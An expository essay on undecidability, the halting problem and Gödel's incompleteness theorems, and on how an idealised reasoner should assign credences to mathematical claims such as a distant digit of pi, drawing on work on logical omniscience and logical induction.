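# Undecidability, the Halting Problem and the Limits of Certainty for a Formal Reasoner

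## Proofs, programs and degrees of belief

Mathematical logic uses mathematics to study proof and calculation, and its best-known results are about their limits. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and precise enough for a machine to check proofs from it, then some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that some families of yes-or-no questions have no general method of solution. The most famous is the halting problem, the task of determining, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

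These theorems also bear on epistemology, the theory of knowledge and belief. Philosophers usually use probabilities to describe a reasoner who is unsure about things like the weather, dice or a patient's illness. Arithmetical truths don't vary with circumstances, but even an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and no slips, might need probabilities for some of them. It wouldn't need them for a distant digit of pi, because a long enough calculation gives the digit. For other sentences, whether it needs them depends on exactly which powers the idealisation grants.

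### Formal systems

A formal system, or theory, is a language together with axioms and rules of inference, all exact enough that a machine can check whether a list of lines is a proof. In one very small system, each sentence is a sum written as a row of strokes, a plus sign, a second row, either = or ≠, and a third row. The system has one axiom and three rules.

- Axiom: I+I=II.
- Rule 1: from a+b=c, infer the same equation with one more stroke in a and one more in c.
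- Rule 2: from a+b=c, infer the same equation with one more stroke in b and one more in c.
- Rule 3: from a+b=c, infer a+b≠d, where d is any row whose length differs from that of c.

A proof that two and two make four takes three lines: the axiom I+I=II, then II+I=III by Rule 1, then II+II=IIII by Rule 2. Someone who doesn't understand addition can check the proof by confirming that each line is either the axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules.

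That is already enough to make the theorems listable. A machine can write out every finite sequence of sentences, shorter ones first, check each sequence, and print the last line whenever the sequence is a proof. Every theorem eventually appears, but a sentence that hasn't appeared after a million pages may still appear on the next one. A mechanical test for proofs therefore differs from a mechanical test for theorems. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing them, because strong theories usually have no mechanical test for theorems.

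The stroke theory is consistent, since it proves no contradiction, and sound, since it proves only truths. It is also complete, which means that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language (to refute a sentence is to prove its denial). Small changes to the theory can remove one of these properties and keep the other two. Without Rule 2, the theory still proves only truths, but every theorem has a single stroke after the plus sign. It can therefore prove neither I+II=III nor I+II≠III, and logicians call such a sentence independent of the theory. If we instead keep Rule 2 and change the axiom to I+I=I, the theory proves II+II=III, and its answer to every sum is one too small. This theory is consistent and complete, but it is unsound because every equation it proves is false.

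If a theory is both consistent and complete, we can test whether a sentence is a theorem by running through the listing of theorems until either the sentence or its negation appears. An inconsistent theory is complete only in a useless way, because in ordinary logic any sentence can be proved from a contradiction.

Two theories matter most below. Peano arithmetic, or PA, has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Induction is the principle that if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, induction supplies a separate axiom for each formula of the language, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. The other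 theory, ZFC, is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZF is the same theory without that axiom). Its axioms are about sets and suffice for all ordinary mathematics.

Gödel's first theorem applies to both. An unprovable sentence can be added as a new axiom, but if the enlarged theory is consistent and its axioms are still machine-checkable, there will be other sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. "Unprovable" therefore always means unprovable in a particular theory. Some theories of numbers are complete, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. A theory can also be complete if its axioms need not be machine-checkable. The set of all true arithmetical sentences is sound and complete by definition, but, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes, the incompleteness theorem rules out any mechanical set of axioms for it.

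### Machines that halt and machines that do not

Showing that no method exists for a task requires an exact definition of a method, and Turing supplied one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. In the modern version, the machine stops when it enters a special halting state.

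The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes one machine that never halts and one that does. The one that never halts has two states. In the first state it writes 0, moves right and switches to the second; in the second it writes 1, moves right and switches back. Started on a blank tape, it prints 0101… forever. The other machine adds two numbers. Its input is two blocks of 1s with a single gap between them, and a block of length n+1 stands for the number n. For 3+4, the tape holds four 1s, a gap and five 1s. The machine erases the first 1, fills the gap with a 1, goes back, erases one more 1 and halts, leaving eight 1s, which stand for 7.

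We can prove that the first machine never halts without running it. Each of its states leads only to the other, so it can never reach the halting state. But no general method can determine whether every program halts, because Turing showed how to construct, for any proposed halting test, a program on which that test fails.

Turing's definition of computability puts no limit on tape or time. Some computable functions would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, so calling a function uncomputable is a strong claim: no machine can compute it, even with unlimited memory and time. A universal machine can simulate any other machine whose description is on its tape, so it makes no difference whether we speak of machines or programs.

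The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can perform every mechanical calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines a method as mechanical if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, could in principle be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. Because this definition is informal, the thesis isn't a theorem of the usual kind. Emil Post, a logician who devised a similar machine model the same year as Turing, called the thesis a working hypothesis and complained that Church had disguised it as a definition.

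The evidence for the thesis is nevertheless very good. Church's proposal and several later ones looked nothing like Turing's, but all of them turned out to define the same class of functions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* also sets out Turing's more direct argument. A human clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine can carry out the clerk's work step by step. Gödel had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and seems to have accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis.

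Under the Church–Turing thesis, a theorem about Turing machines applies to every rule-following method. One such theorem ruled out something David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had hoped for. They wrote in their 1928 logic textbook that they expected a computational treatment of logical formulas to be possible. They cut the sentence from the 1938 edition.

### Two meanings of "undecidable"

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two uses of the word "undecidable". A single sentence is undecidable in a given theory when the theory neither proves nor refutes it, though "independent" is the clearer word for this. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no one algorithm terminates with the correct answer for every member. An example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole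 numbers.

The second use makes no sense for a single question. If a yes-or-no question has an answer, then either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. We may not know which, but the definition requires only that a correct algorithm exist. The same argument covers any finite family of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) points out that a problem with ν instances has 2^ν possible tables of answers, and a program that prints from the right table solves it. So a claim that one particular conjecture is undecidable needs to specify a theory.

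The two notions are connected. Suppose a theory can express every question in an undecidable family and never proves a wrong answer to one. If the theory settled every question, an algorithm could answer any of them by listing theorems until the relevant sentence or its negation appeared. No algorithm can do this for the whole family, so at least one of the sentences must be independent of the theory. Poonen adds that infinitely many must be, because an algorithm could handle finitely many exceptions with a stored table.

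The reverse inference fails, as a recent result from physics shows. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, considers particles on a square grid, each with d basic states. One rule governs every pair of horizontal neighbours and another governs every pair of vertical neighbours. The rules are "frustration-free" if, on grids of every size, some overall state gives every interaction its lowest energy. For each fixed d there are infinitely many possible rules, but there is a cutoff size L(d) such that any rules that pass the test on a grid of that size pass it on all grids. The problem is therefore decidable for each d, because an algorithm only needs to check that one finite grid.

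Yet Shiraishi also constructs particular rules that are frustration-free exactly if ZFC is consistent, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that they are frustration-free. A cutoff exists for those rules, and ZFC proves this, but ZFC cannot prove of any particular number that it is large enough. No program computes a valid L(d) from d either. As with the "yes" program and the "no" program, but in a less trivial setting, the existence of an algorithm is of little use to a reasoner seeking certainty if the reasoner has no way to find out which algorithm it is.

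### Three kinds of claim about programs

Independent sentences differ widely in what a reasoner can learn about them. Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their form, and the first few classes are easiest to understand in terms of programs.

| Class | Typical claim | A finite run can confirm it if true | A finite run can refute it if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | this program halts | yes | no |
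| Π1 | this program never halts | no | yes |
| Π2 | this program halts on every input | no | no |

Many ordinary statements fit the scheme. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is Π1, because it amounts to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample never stops. "There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2" is Π2. A program can take a number n and search for such a pair beyond n, and the statement amounts to the claim that this program halts for every n. A successful search for one n confirms only one of infinitely many instances, and a long search without success doesn't refute the claim, since the next pair may lie further out.

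The table covers only what one can learn by running a program and watching it. Proofs can establish more. For example, a one-line argument proves that the two-state printing machine never halts, which is a Π1 fact.

If a program halts, the record of its run can be turned into a proof in PA, or even in a much weaker theory, that it halts. PA therefore proves every true Σ1 sentence. A false Π1 sentence is always refutable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes for Gödel's own unprovable sentence. So any Π1 sentence independent of PA is true, and any Σ1 sentence independent of PA is false.

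Showing that a sentence is independent of ZFC can show that it is true without proving it in ZFC. Poonen explains this apparent paradox using an equation that has no whole-number solutions, although ZFC cannot prove that it has none. The reasoning, carried out in ZFC, proves only that if ZFC is consistent and proves only truths about whole numbers, then the equation has no solution. ZFC cannot prove the "if" part unless it is inconsistent. A reasoner who accepts that the equation has no solution is therefore trusting ZFC beyond what ZFC can prove.

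Even this indirect method fails for Π2 sentences, because the independence of a Π2 sentence from PA doesn't by itself show whether the sentence is true. Some sentences of set theory, such as the continuum hypothesis, aren't claims about programs at all.

### Credence and coherence

A reasoner who can neither prove nor refute a sentence may still lean one way. Credences measure the lean. They are degrees of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. Titelbaum, in *Precise Credences*, gives the standard rules for them, which are the axioms of probability. Writing c(X) for the credence in X:

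- c(X) is never below 0.
- c(X) = 1 if X is a tautology, a sentence true by its logical form, such as "it halts or it doesn't".
- If X and Y cannot both be true, then c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y).

Several familiar constraints follow. The credences in X and in its denial add up to 1. If X logically implies Y, the credence in Y is at least as high as the credence in X. Logically equivalent sentences get equal credence.

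The usual defence of obeying the probability axioms is the sure-loss or "Dutch book" argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The argument treats a credence as a fair price, so someone with credence 0.51 in S should be willing to pay 51 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if S is true. In an example from the encyclopedia, a person has credence 0.51 in S and also 0.51 in its denial. That person should be willing to pay $1.02 for a ticket on each, but exactly one ticket will return a dollar, so they lose two cents whether or not S is true.

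1. The person pays $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if S is true.
2. The person pays $0.51 for a ticket worth $1 if S is false.
3. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person has spent $1.02 to get back $1.00, whatever the truth about S.

Any violation of the axioms allows a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A converse theorem from 1955 shows that prices that obey the axioms do not, at least for finite sets of bets. The statistician Bruno de Finetti called credences "coherent" when no such set of bets can be made against them.

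The argument is weak as advice about money, because people can decline to bet, and the incoherent person would be sure to gain if the bookmaker bought the same tickets instead of selling them. It works better as a diagnosis. The person in the example values a guaranteed dollar at $1.02, which is a mistake whether or not anyone exploits it.

In mathematics, credences are coherent if they obey the probability axioms and also give 1 to whatever the reasoner's theory proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. The sure-loss argument seems to support this definition too, because anyone who sells a dollar ticket on a theorem for 60 cents is bound to lose 40. But the argument looks least convincing here. If the reasoner hasn't found a proof and has no idea whether one exists, a credence of 0.5 seems more sensible than guessing 1, even though 0.5 guarantees a loss and the guess might not. No mechanical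 test can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem. The argument also assumes that somebody eventually settles the bets. If a program runs forever and nobody finds a proof that it does, the holder of a ticket on "this program never halts" has won but can never collect.

### Four idealised reasoners

How much of this matters depends on the reasoner. Four idealisations are worth keeping apart, since each removes a different source of doubt.

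A bounded reasoner has had time for only some computations, so it may be unsure of things that a longer calculation would settle. It may also be unable to keep its degrees of belief coherent, because coherence requires certainty about theorems it hasn't yet proved.

A deductively closed reasoner assigns credence 1 to every sentence its axioms prove and credence 0 to every sentence they refute. It needs no extra work to be coherent, and it can be uncertain only about independent sentences, which its axioms neither prove nor refute.

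A limit reasoner is a computable process that may revise its answers for ever and is judged by the answers it settles on. For the halting problem, it can start with the answer "never halts", run the program, and switch to "halts" if the program stops. This rule settles on the correct answer for every program after at most one revision. But while a program is still running, the reasoner can't tell from the run whether its current answer is final. Π2 sentences are harder, because no computable revision rule settles on the correct answer to all of them.

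An oracle reasoner gets correct answers to every halting question about ordinary programs. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the oracle isn't a program. Such a reasoner can settle any Σ1 or Π1 sentence with one question. A Π2 sentence amounts to the claim that a certain program halts on every input, so the reasoner can refute a false one by asking the oracle about each input in turn until it finds one on which the program never halts. If the Π2 sentence is true, this search never ends, and the reasoner is in much the same position as an ordinary reasoner faced with a true Π1 sentence.

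A reasoner does not need probabilities for a question if it can reach the right answer and be certain of it. Which of these four can do that, and for which sentences?

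## A distant digit of pi: doubt that computation removes

Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi will probably give about 10% credence to the claim that it is a 7, since there are ten possible digits and no obvious reason to favour any of them. The digits already calculated support this figure. According to the University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places*, the first million decimals contain 99,800 sevens, or 9.98%. The rarest digit appears 99,548 times and the most common 100,359 times.

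Yet the digit is not random. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that it was still an open problem whether pi is "normal" in base 10, meaning that all strings of digits of the same length turn up equally often in the long run. Even a proof of normality wouldn't make any single digit random. The 10% measures what the person doesn't know, as a credence should, but the probability axioms rule out a credence of 10% here.

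### Why the axioms forbid 10%

Call the claim that the digit is a 7 "D".

1. A finite calculation shows whether D is true, so PA either proves D or refutes it.
2. Suppose D is true. Then PA proves D, and it also proves "if 1+1=2, then D", because a provable sentence follows from anything.
3. The credence in D must therefore be at least as high as the credence in 1+1=2. (When X implies Y, c(Y) = c(X) + c(Y and not X), and the last term is never negative.)
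4. The person is certain that 1+1=2, so c(D) must be 1.
5. If D is false, the same steps apply to its denial. The denial gets credence 1, which leaves 0 for D.

So the only permitted credences are 1 and 0, and the person can't tell which is right without calculating the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with the same digit.

The argument depends on D being provable if it is true. Suppose it rained in Lisbon last night. Then "if 1+1=2, it rained in Lisbon" is true, in the weak sense that logicians give to "if". But arithmetic doesn't prove it, so someone who hasn't seen the weather report can assign rain a probability of 50% without violating any axiom.

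Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. If rational credences must obey the probability axioms, a rational person must be certain of every logical truth, and must be at least as confident of any consequence as of the claims that imply it. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives examples where this seems far too demanding. By this standard, it would have been irrational to be less than certain of Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved it, or to give different credences to the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma before mathematicians proved them equivalent given the rest of set theory.

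### Changing one's mind by thinking

The statistician I. J. Good described the problem in 1950, in a book whose first draft Alan Turing had read. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, took as an example the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. It is natural, at least when betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but Good's own axioms required 1 or 0. (Counting from the decimal point, the millionth digit is a 1.)

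Good's remedy was to change one axiom so that two equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 once you have proved it. If you find a contradiction in a set of beliefs, the set is *now* unreasonable, but it may have been reasonable before.

This allows a kind of learning that the original axioms exclude. Yuan gives the example of guessing whether a large, complicated number N is prime. A sensible first estimate of the probability is 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about 100 digits. If you then notice that N is odd, the estimate doubles to about 1 in 115, and if you check that 3 doesn't divide N, the estimate rises to about 1 in 77. Each update comes from learning more about N, without any new information about the outside world.

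Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of personal probability, raised a practical version of the problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). A person asked to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

Suppose a ticket costs 5 cents and pays a dollar if D is true. At a credence of 10% the ticket is worth 10 cents, so buying it gains 5 cents on average. Someone who calculates first will buy only if the digit is a 7, gaining 95 cents one time in ten, or 9.5 cents on average. The calculation is therefore worth 4.5 cents, and if it costs more than that, it is better to buy the ticket without calculating. But a coherent person can't reason like this, because their credence in D is already 1 or 0, so the calculation is worth nothing to them. Savage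 wondered whether the theory could be changed to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such change would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

### Asking for less coherence

Ian Hacking proposed such a change the same year. His *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), a reprint of the 1967 paper, opens with Savage's remark about pi. As Dogramaci presents the proposal, you need to give credence 1 to a logical truth only when you know that it is one, and your credence in "A or B" needs to equal the sum of your credences in A and B only when you know that A and B exclude each other.

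This rule gives mostly sensible results for the digit. Everyone knows the digit can't be both a 7 and an 8, so a person who gives 10% to each must give 20% to "it is a 7 or an 8". Everyone also knows exactly one of the ten digits is right, so the ten credences must add up to 100%. A person may therefore give 10% to each digit, but may not give 10% to "it is a 7" and 95% to "it isn't".

But Hacking's rule also allows 91% for 7 and 1% for each of the other digits. Good's axiom has the same gap, and Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't settle what the probabilities should be before a proof arrives. They add that a good reasoner should be guided by how often similar claims are true, which for digits of pi means about 10%. Their own algorithm, a "logical inductor", eventually does this if late digits are hard to predict. I think their objection is right, but it shows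 only that Hacking's rule is incomplete. Ordinary probability theory is incomplete in the same way, since it allows someone to be 91% sure, for no reason, that a die will land on 6.

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) approaches the problem from the philosophy of science. Scientists often gain confidence in a theory when they discover that it explains something they already knew. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, calls this the problem of "new explanation of common knowledge". If scientists considering a theory T already have credence 1 in the evidence e, Bayes' theorem gives c(T given e) = c(T), so e can't raise their credence in T. Garber answered that the scientists learn a logical fact, that T implies e. He therefore added sentences of that form to the reasoner's language and let them have credences between 0 and 1.

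The philosopher David Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's article. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and you are 50% sure that it is right. A friend tells you that when the height is zero, your formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test. If there was also a 10% chance that your formula was wrong and would pass anyway, your credence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, even though you already knew the area of a ring.

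For the digit, Garber's method adds ten new sentences, one for each possible value, such as "arithmetic implies that the digit is a 7", and gives each a credence of 10%. Doing the calculation shows the reasoner which of the ten is true, and it updates its other credences by Bayes' theorem. But Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", which is demanding. The whole calculation of the digit can be written as one enormous formula of this type, which is a tautology exactly if the digit is a 7. So the reasoner would have to be certain about that formula while remaining unsure about the digit.

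Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) avoids this by limiting which sentences the reasoner considers. Roughly, the reasoner works with a finite set of sentences at any one time, and the credences have to be coherent only within that set. The set can include the ten claims about the digit without the thousands of intermediate results that would settle which claim is true. As the calculation proceeds, the set grows and the credences change. A person's credence in D therefore depends on which sentences they are working with, and Gaifman accepts this consequence.

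Another option is to keep the axioms, admit that 10% violates them, and ask how badly. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discussed what such probabilities could mean in a 2012 article, and in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019) they propose "rates of incoherence" as a guide to uncertainty about mathematics. A rate of incoherence measures the loss that a set of prices guarantees, relative to the size of the bets. If the digit isn't a 7, someone who pays 10 cents for the dollar ticket is sure to lose 10 cents, while someone who pays 90 cents is sure to lose 90, so the second price is much more incoherent. If the digit is a 7, the first price is more incoherent, because someone who sells the ticket for 10 cents loses 90, while someone who sells it for 90 loses only 10. So you can't work out your own rate of incoherence without calculating the digit, and I don't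 see how the rate alone could give you a reason to choose 10%.

### Does rationality require certainty?

All these proposals assume that the omniscience requirement is flawed. Many philosophers instead accept it as an ideal that people can only approach.

One argument for obeying the probability axioms concerns accuracy. For any credences that break the axioms, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every logically possible situation. This is true for the digit but not very helpful, because the more accurate credences are just certainty in whichever digit is correct. Dogramaci replies that rationality is different from accuracy, and that it is not rational to believe a theorem without knowing of any proof.

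The known digits of pi support this reply. Suppose we score credences at each position by squaring the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for the right digit and 0 for the others) and adding the ten results, so lower is better. Someone who gives 10% to every digit scores 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 at every position. Someone who is always certain of a 7 scores 0 when right and 2 when wrong, which averages 1.80 over the first million decimals. The second person is perfectly coherent about the 99,800 positions where the digit is 7, but they can't tell which positions those are without calculating.

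David Christensen (2004) defended the ideal with an example. Kelly knows that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger, and knows that she is near one, but doesn't conclude that she is in danger. This is clearly a failure of reason. Christensen argued that someone who never failed in this way would be logically omniscient, since a long enough chain of simple steps can reach any logical consequence.

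Dogramaci thinks this argument is too hasty. Kelly has every reason to care whether she is in danger, and she can reach the conclusion in one step. Dogramaci follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman in holding that people should avoid cluttering their minds with consequences that don't matter to them. They are required to draw a conclusion only if they are interested in it, or ought to be, and either it follows simply from what they know or they recognise that it follows. Rationality doesn't require anyone to calculate faster or to carry out every possible calculation. Christensen also compared ideal rationality to ideal chess, which we understand well although nobody can play it. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make a move, while a believer can have no opinion.

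This works for someone who has never thought about the 87,653rd digit. It works less well for Savage's gambler, who is interested in the digit and has to decide whether to buy the ticket. Each line of the calculation is a simple step from the one before, so if interest turns simple steps into duties, the gambler may have a duty to go through all of them. The best reason not to is Savage's, that the calculation costs too much.

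Dogramaci suggests replacing the axioms with rules for revising credences. For example, a person who is considering a claim, along with evidence that puts them in a position to know it, must raise their credence in it to 1. The gambler may then have a credence of 10% before the calculation but not after it. That seems right to me, and close to what Good had in mind.

### How the calculation ends

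None of these disputes affects a reasoner with unlimited time, because there is a program that finds the digit and then stops. It works by bounding pi between fractions. Archimedes showed that pi lies between 223/71 and 22/7, roughly 3.1408 and 3.1429. Both numbers begin 3.14, so the first two decimals are settled, but the third could be 0, 1 or 2. The tighter bounds 333/106 and 355/113, roughly 3.14151 and 3.14159, show that it is 1.

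To find the 87,653rd digit, the program keeps tightening the bounds until they agree to that many places. They must eventually agree, because they could disagree forever only if pi lay exactly on the boundary between two digits. That would make pi a fraction, but pi is irrational. An ordinary computer finishes the calculation quickly.

Yuan's own example is the 10^100th digit. Alexander Yee, whose software many of the record calculations have used, lists a record of 62.8 trillion digits in August 2021, and later records are still minute next to 10^100. People may never be able to do better than giving each possible value of that digit a 10% probability. But only a bounded reasoner needs a probability for this or any other particular digit of pi, because the same program would eventually find the digit and stop. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory could run the program and be certain,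 and a deductively closed reasoner would already know the digit, since it follows from its axioms.

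## A program that defeats any halting test

We can prove, without running it, that the program that finds the 87,653rd digit of pi will stop, because pi is irrational. Most programs come with no such guarantee. If an unfamiliar program has been running for a week, we can't tell from that alone whether it will stop tomorrow or run forever. We would like a general test that takes the text of any program and determines whether it halts.

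No such test exists. The proof takes only a few lines, and for every candidate test it constructs a specific program that runs forever without the test detecting this.

### The proof

A halting tester is a program that takes the text of a program p and an input x, then prints "halts", prints "never halts", or runs forever without printing anything. Anything it prints must be true. A program that never prints anything therefore counts as a halting tester, though a useless one.

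The input x can be the text of a program, because a text is a string of symbols. For example, a word counter can count the words in its own source code. In the proof, a program runs on its own text.

1. Take any tester T that never prints a false answer.
2. Write a program Q whose input is the text of a program p. Q starts by running T on the question "does p halt on input p?"
3. If T prints "never halts", Q halts immediately. If T prints "halts", Q enters an infinite loop. Until T prints something, Q does nothing except run T.
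4. Run Q on its own text, so that the question becomes "does Q halt on input Q?"
5. If T printed "never halts", Q would halt, and the answer would be false. If T printed "halts", Q would loop forever, and the answer would again be false. T never prints a false answer, so it prints neither.
6. Q therefore goes on running T forever. It never halts, and T never prints "never halts".

Textbooks usually assume that T always answers, then derive a contradiction. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the argument this way. If we allow T to print nothing, the conclusion is more informative. Q never halts on input Q, and anyone who is certain that T makes no mistakes can be certain of this.

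Suppose T runs p on x and records every complete configuration, meaning the machine's state, the contents of its tape and the position of its head. If p halts, T prints "halts". If a configuration repeats, the machine must repeat the same cycle forever, so T prints "never halts". Any answer T prints is correct. But when Q runs on its own text, T simulates Q, the simulated Q runs its own copy of T, that copy simulates another Q, and so on. The records keep growing, so no configuration repeats and T prints nothing.

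A programmer could improve T so that it recognises this nest of simulations and prints "never halts" for Q. But the improved tester is a different program, so step 2 produces a new Q that the improved tester misses. The same happens after every later improvement. Software tools already prove that many practical programs terminate, but no tester can cover every case.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper, usually credited with this theorem, never mentions halting, and that its machines are meant to print digits forever. Turing proved that no method determines whether a given machine will ever print the symbol 0. This is almost the same problem, because we can alter any machine so that it halts when it would have printed a 0. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis used the phrase "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Hamkins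 and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the 1936 paper contains nearly all the ideas used in the argument.

The trick of doing the opposite works against more than halting tests. Hamkins and Nenu apply it to an adder that takes two programs, each printing the decimal digits of a number one at a time, and prints the digits of the sum. Suppose the inputs are programs for 0.222… and for a number b that begins 0.777…, so that the sum begins either 0.999… or 1.000…. A standard construction lets the program for b use its own text, so it can run the adder on this sum while it prints 7s. If the adder's answer begins with 0, the program switches to 8s, which makes the sum greater than 1. If the answer begins with 1, it switches to 0s, which makes the sum less than 1. So the adder either makes a mistake or never prints a digit. This problem doesn't arise for the program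 for pi, because pi can't lie exactly on the boundary between two digits.

### From halting to incompleteness

Now suppose the tester searches for proofs. Given p and x, it lists the theorems of PA one after another. It prints "halts" if it finds the theorem "p halts on input x", and "never halts" if it finds "p never halts on input x". If PA is sound, every answer it prints is correct.

Let N be the program Q built from this tester. By the argument above, N never halts on input N, and the tester prints nothing about it. Since the tester goes through every theorem of PA, PA proves neither "N halts on input N" nor "N never halts on input N", even though the second statement is true. This is Gödel's incompleteness theorem for sound theories.

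The argument applies to ZFC as well as PA, and to any other sound theory that has machine-checkable proofs and can express claims about programs. Each of these theories has its own version of N, including the theory we get by adding "N never halts on input N" to PA as an axiom. The earlier argument from Hilbert's tenth problem showed that independent sentences must exist, and this one also shows how to write one down for any such theory.

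For PA and stronger theories, we can also replace soundness with the weaker assumption of consistency. PA can verify any finite stretch of a computation, which rules out both kinds of proof:

- Suppose PA proves "N never halts on input N". If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove the opposite, so the search finds this theorem and N halts. PA can verify the finished run and prove that N halts, so PA is inconsistent after all.
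- Suppose PA proves "N halts on input N". If PA is consistent, the search finds this theorem and N enters its infinite loop. PA can verify that N reaches the loop and that a machine in the loop stays there. It therefore proves that N never halts, and again it is inconsistent.

J. Barkley Rosser found this strengthening, in a different form, in 1936. Gödel's original proof had needed a little more than consistency.

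We can carry out the whole argument inside PA, but this proves only that if PA is consistent, N never halts on input N. PA can't remove the condition because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

If a deductively closed reasoner has the axioms of PA, the probability axioms determine its credence about the digit of pi, but they don't force its credence in "N never halts on input N" to be either 1 or 0. The reasoner could become certain of that statement by adding the consistency of PA as an axiom, but it would then be reasoning from a stronger theory, which has its own N.

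### Why no program can be deductively closed

Church and Turing both also concluded that no mechanical test can identify the theorems of PA. If a program p halts on input x, PA proves "p halts on input x", and if PA is sound, it proves this only when p does halt on x. A mechanical test for the theorems of PA would therefore be a complete halting test, which is impossible.

Hilbert and Ackermann had asked for a method for determining whether a given formula is provable from the rules of logic alone, without any axioms for arithmetic. This is the *Entscheidungsproblem*, German for "decision problem". We can answer it using a weak theory of arithmetic that has only finitely many axioms but still proves every true claim that a program halts. We join its axioms with "and" to make a single sentence A.

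1. If p halts on x, the weak theory proves it, so "if A, then p halts on input x" is provable by logic alone.
2. If logic alone proves "if A, then p halts on input x", then p does halt on x, because A is true of the whole numbers.
3. A method for recognising the truths of logic would therefore be a halting test.

Church published a negative answer first, in April 1936. Turing reached the same answer independently in *On Computable Numbers* (1936). For each machine, he wrote down a formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0.

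So no program can determine everything that a deductively closed reasoner would be certain of. Nor can a program imitate such a reasoner by choosing convenient credences. Coherence allows a choice of credences in independent sentences, but the trick of doing the opposite also shows that no choice makes all the credences computable.

Suppose a program C computes, to within 0.1, the credence that a coherent reasoner who accepts PA gives to each arithmetical sentence. Let R be a program that takes the text of a program p and uses C to compute the credence in "p halts on input p". R loops forever if the result is above 0.5 and halts otherwise. Suppose R is run on its own text. If the result is above 0.5, R loops, and PA can prove that it does, so the credence should be 0. If the result is 0.5 or below, R halts, and PA can prove that too, so the credence should be 1. Either way, C is wrong by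 at least 0.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate to within 0.1.

This makes the problem of logical omniscience worse than it looked for the digit of pi. A reasoner could become coherent about that digit by doing a long calculation, but no computable reasoner can be coherent about all programs, even with unlimited time.

### What running a program can confirm

We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. A single machine can also list every pair of a program and an input for which the program halts. It runs the first pair for one step, then the first two pairs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. It prints each pair that halts, so every halting pair eventually appears on the list.

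A mechanical method can list every combination of program and input that halts, but no such method can list every combination that runs forever. If one could, we could run the two lists side by side and wait for any given combination to appear on one of them, which would be a complete halting test. The same limit applies to methods that search for proofs or patterns instead of just running the program. Any mechanical method that never makes mistakes will fail to confirm some true claim that a program never halts.

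Hamkins and Nenu trace the difficulty to programs that run forever without repeating a configuration, since a machine can recognise programs that halt and programs that repeat an earlier configuration. Some of these difficult programs are easy for people, such as the two-state machine that prints 0101…, which never repeats a configuration because it keeps filling new squares of tape. The program N also runs forever without repeating, but PA cannot prove that it does.

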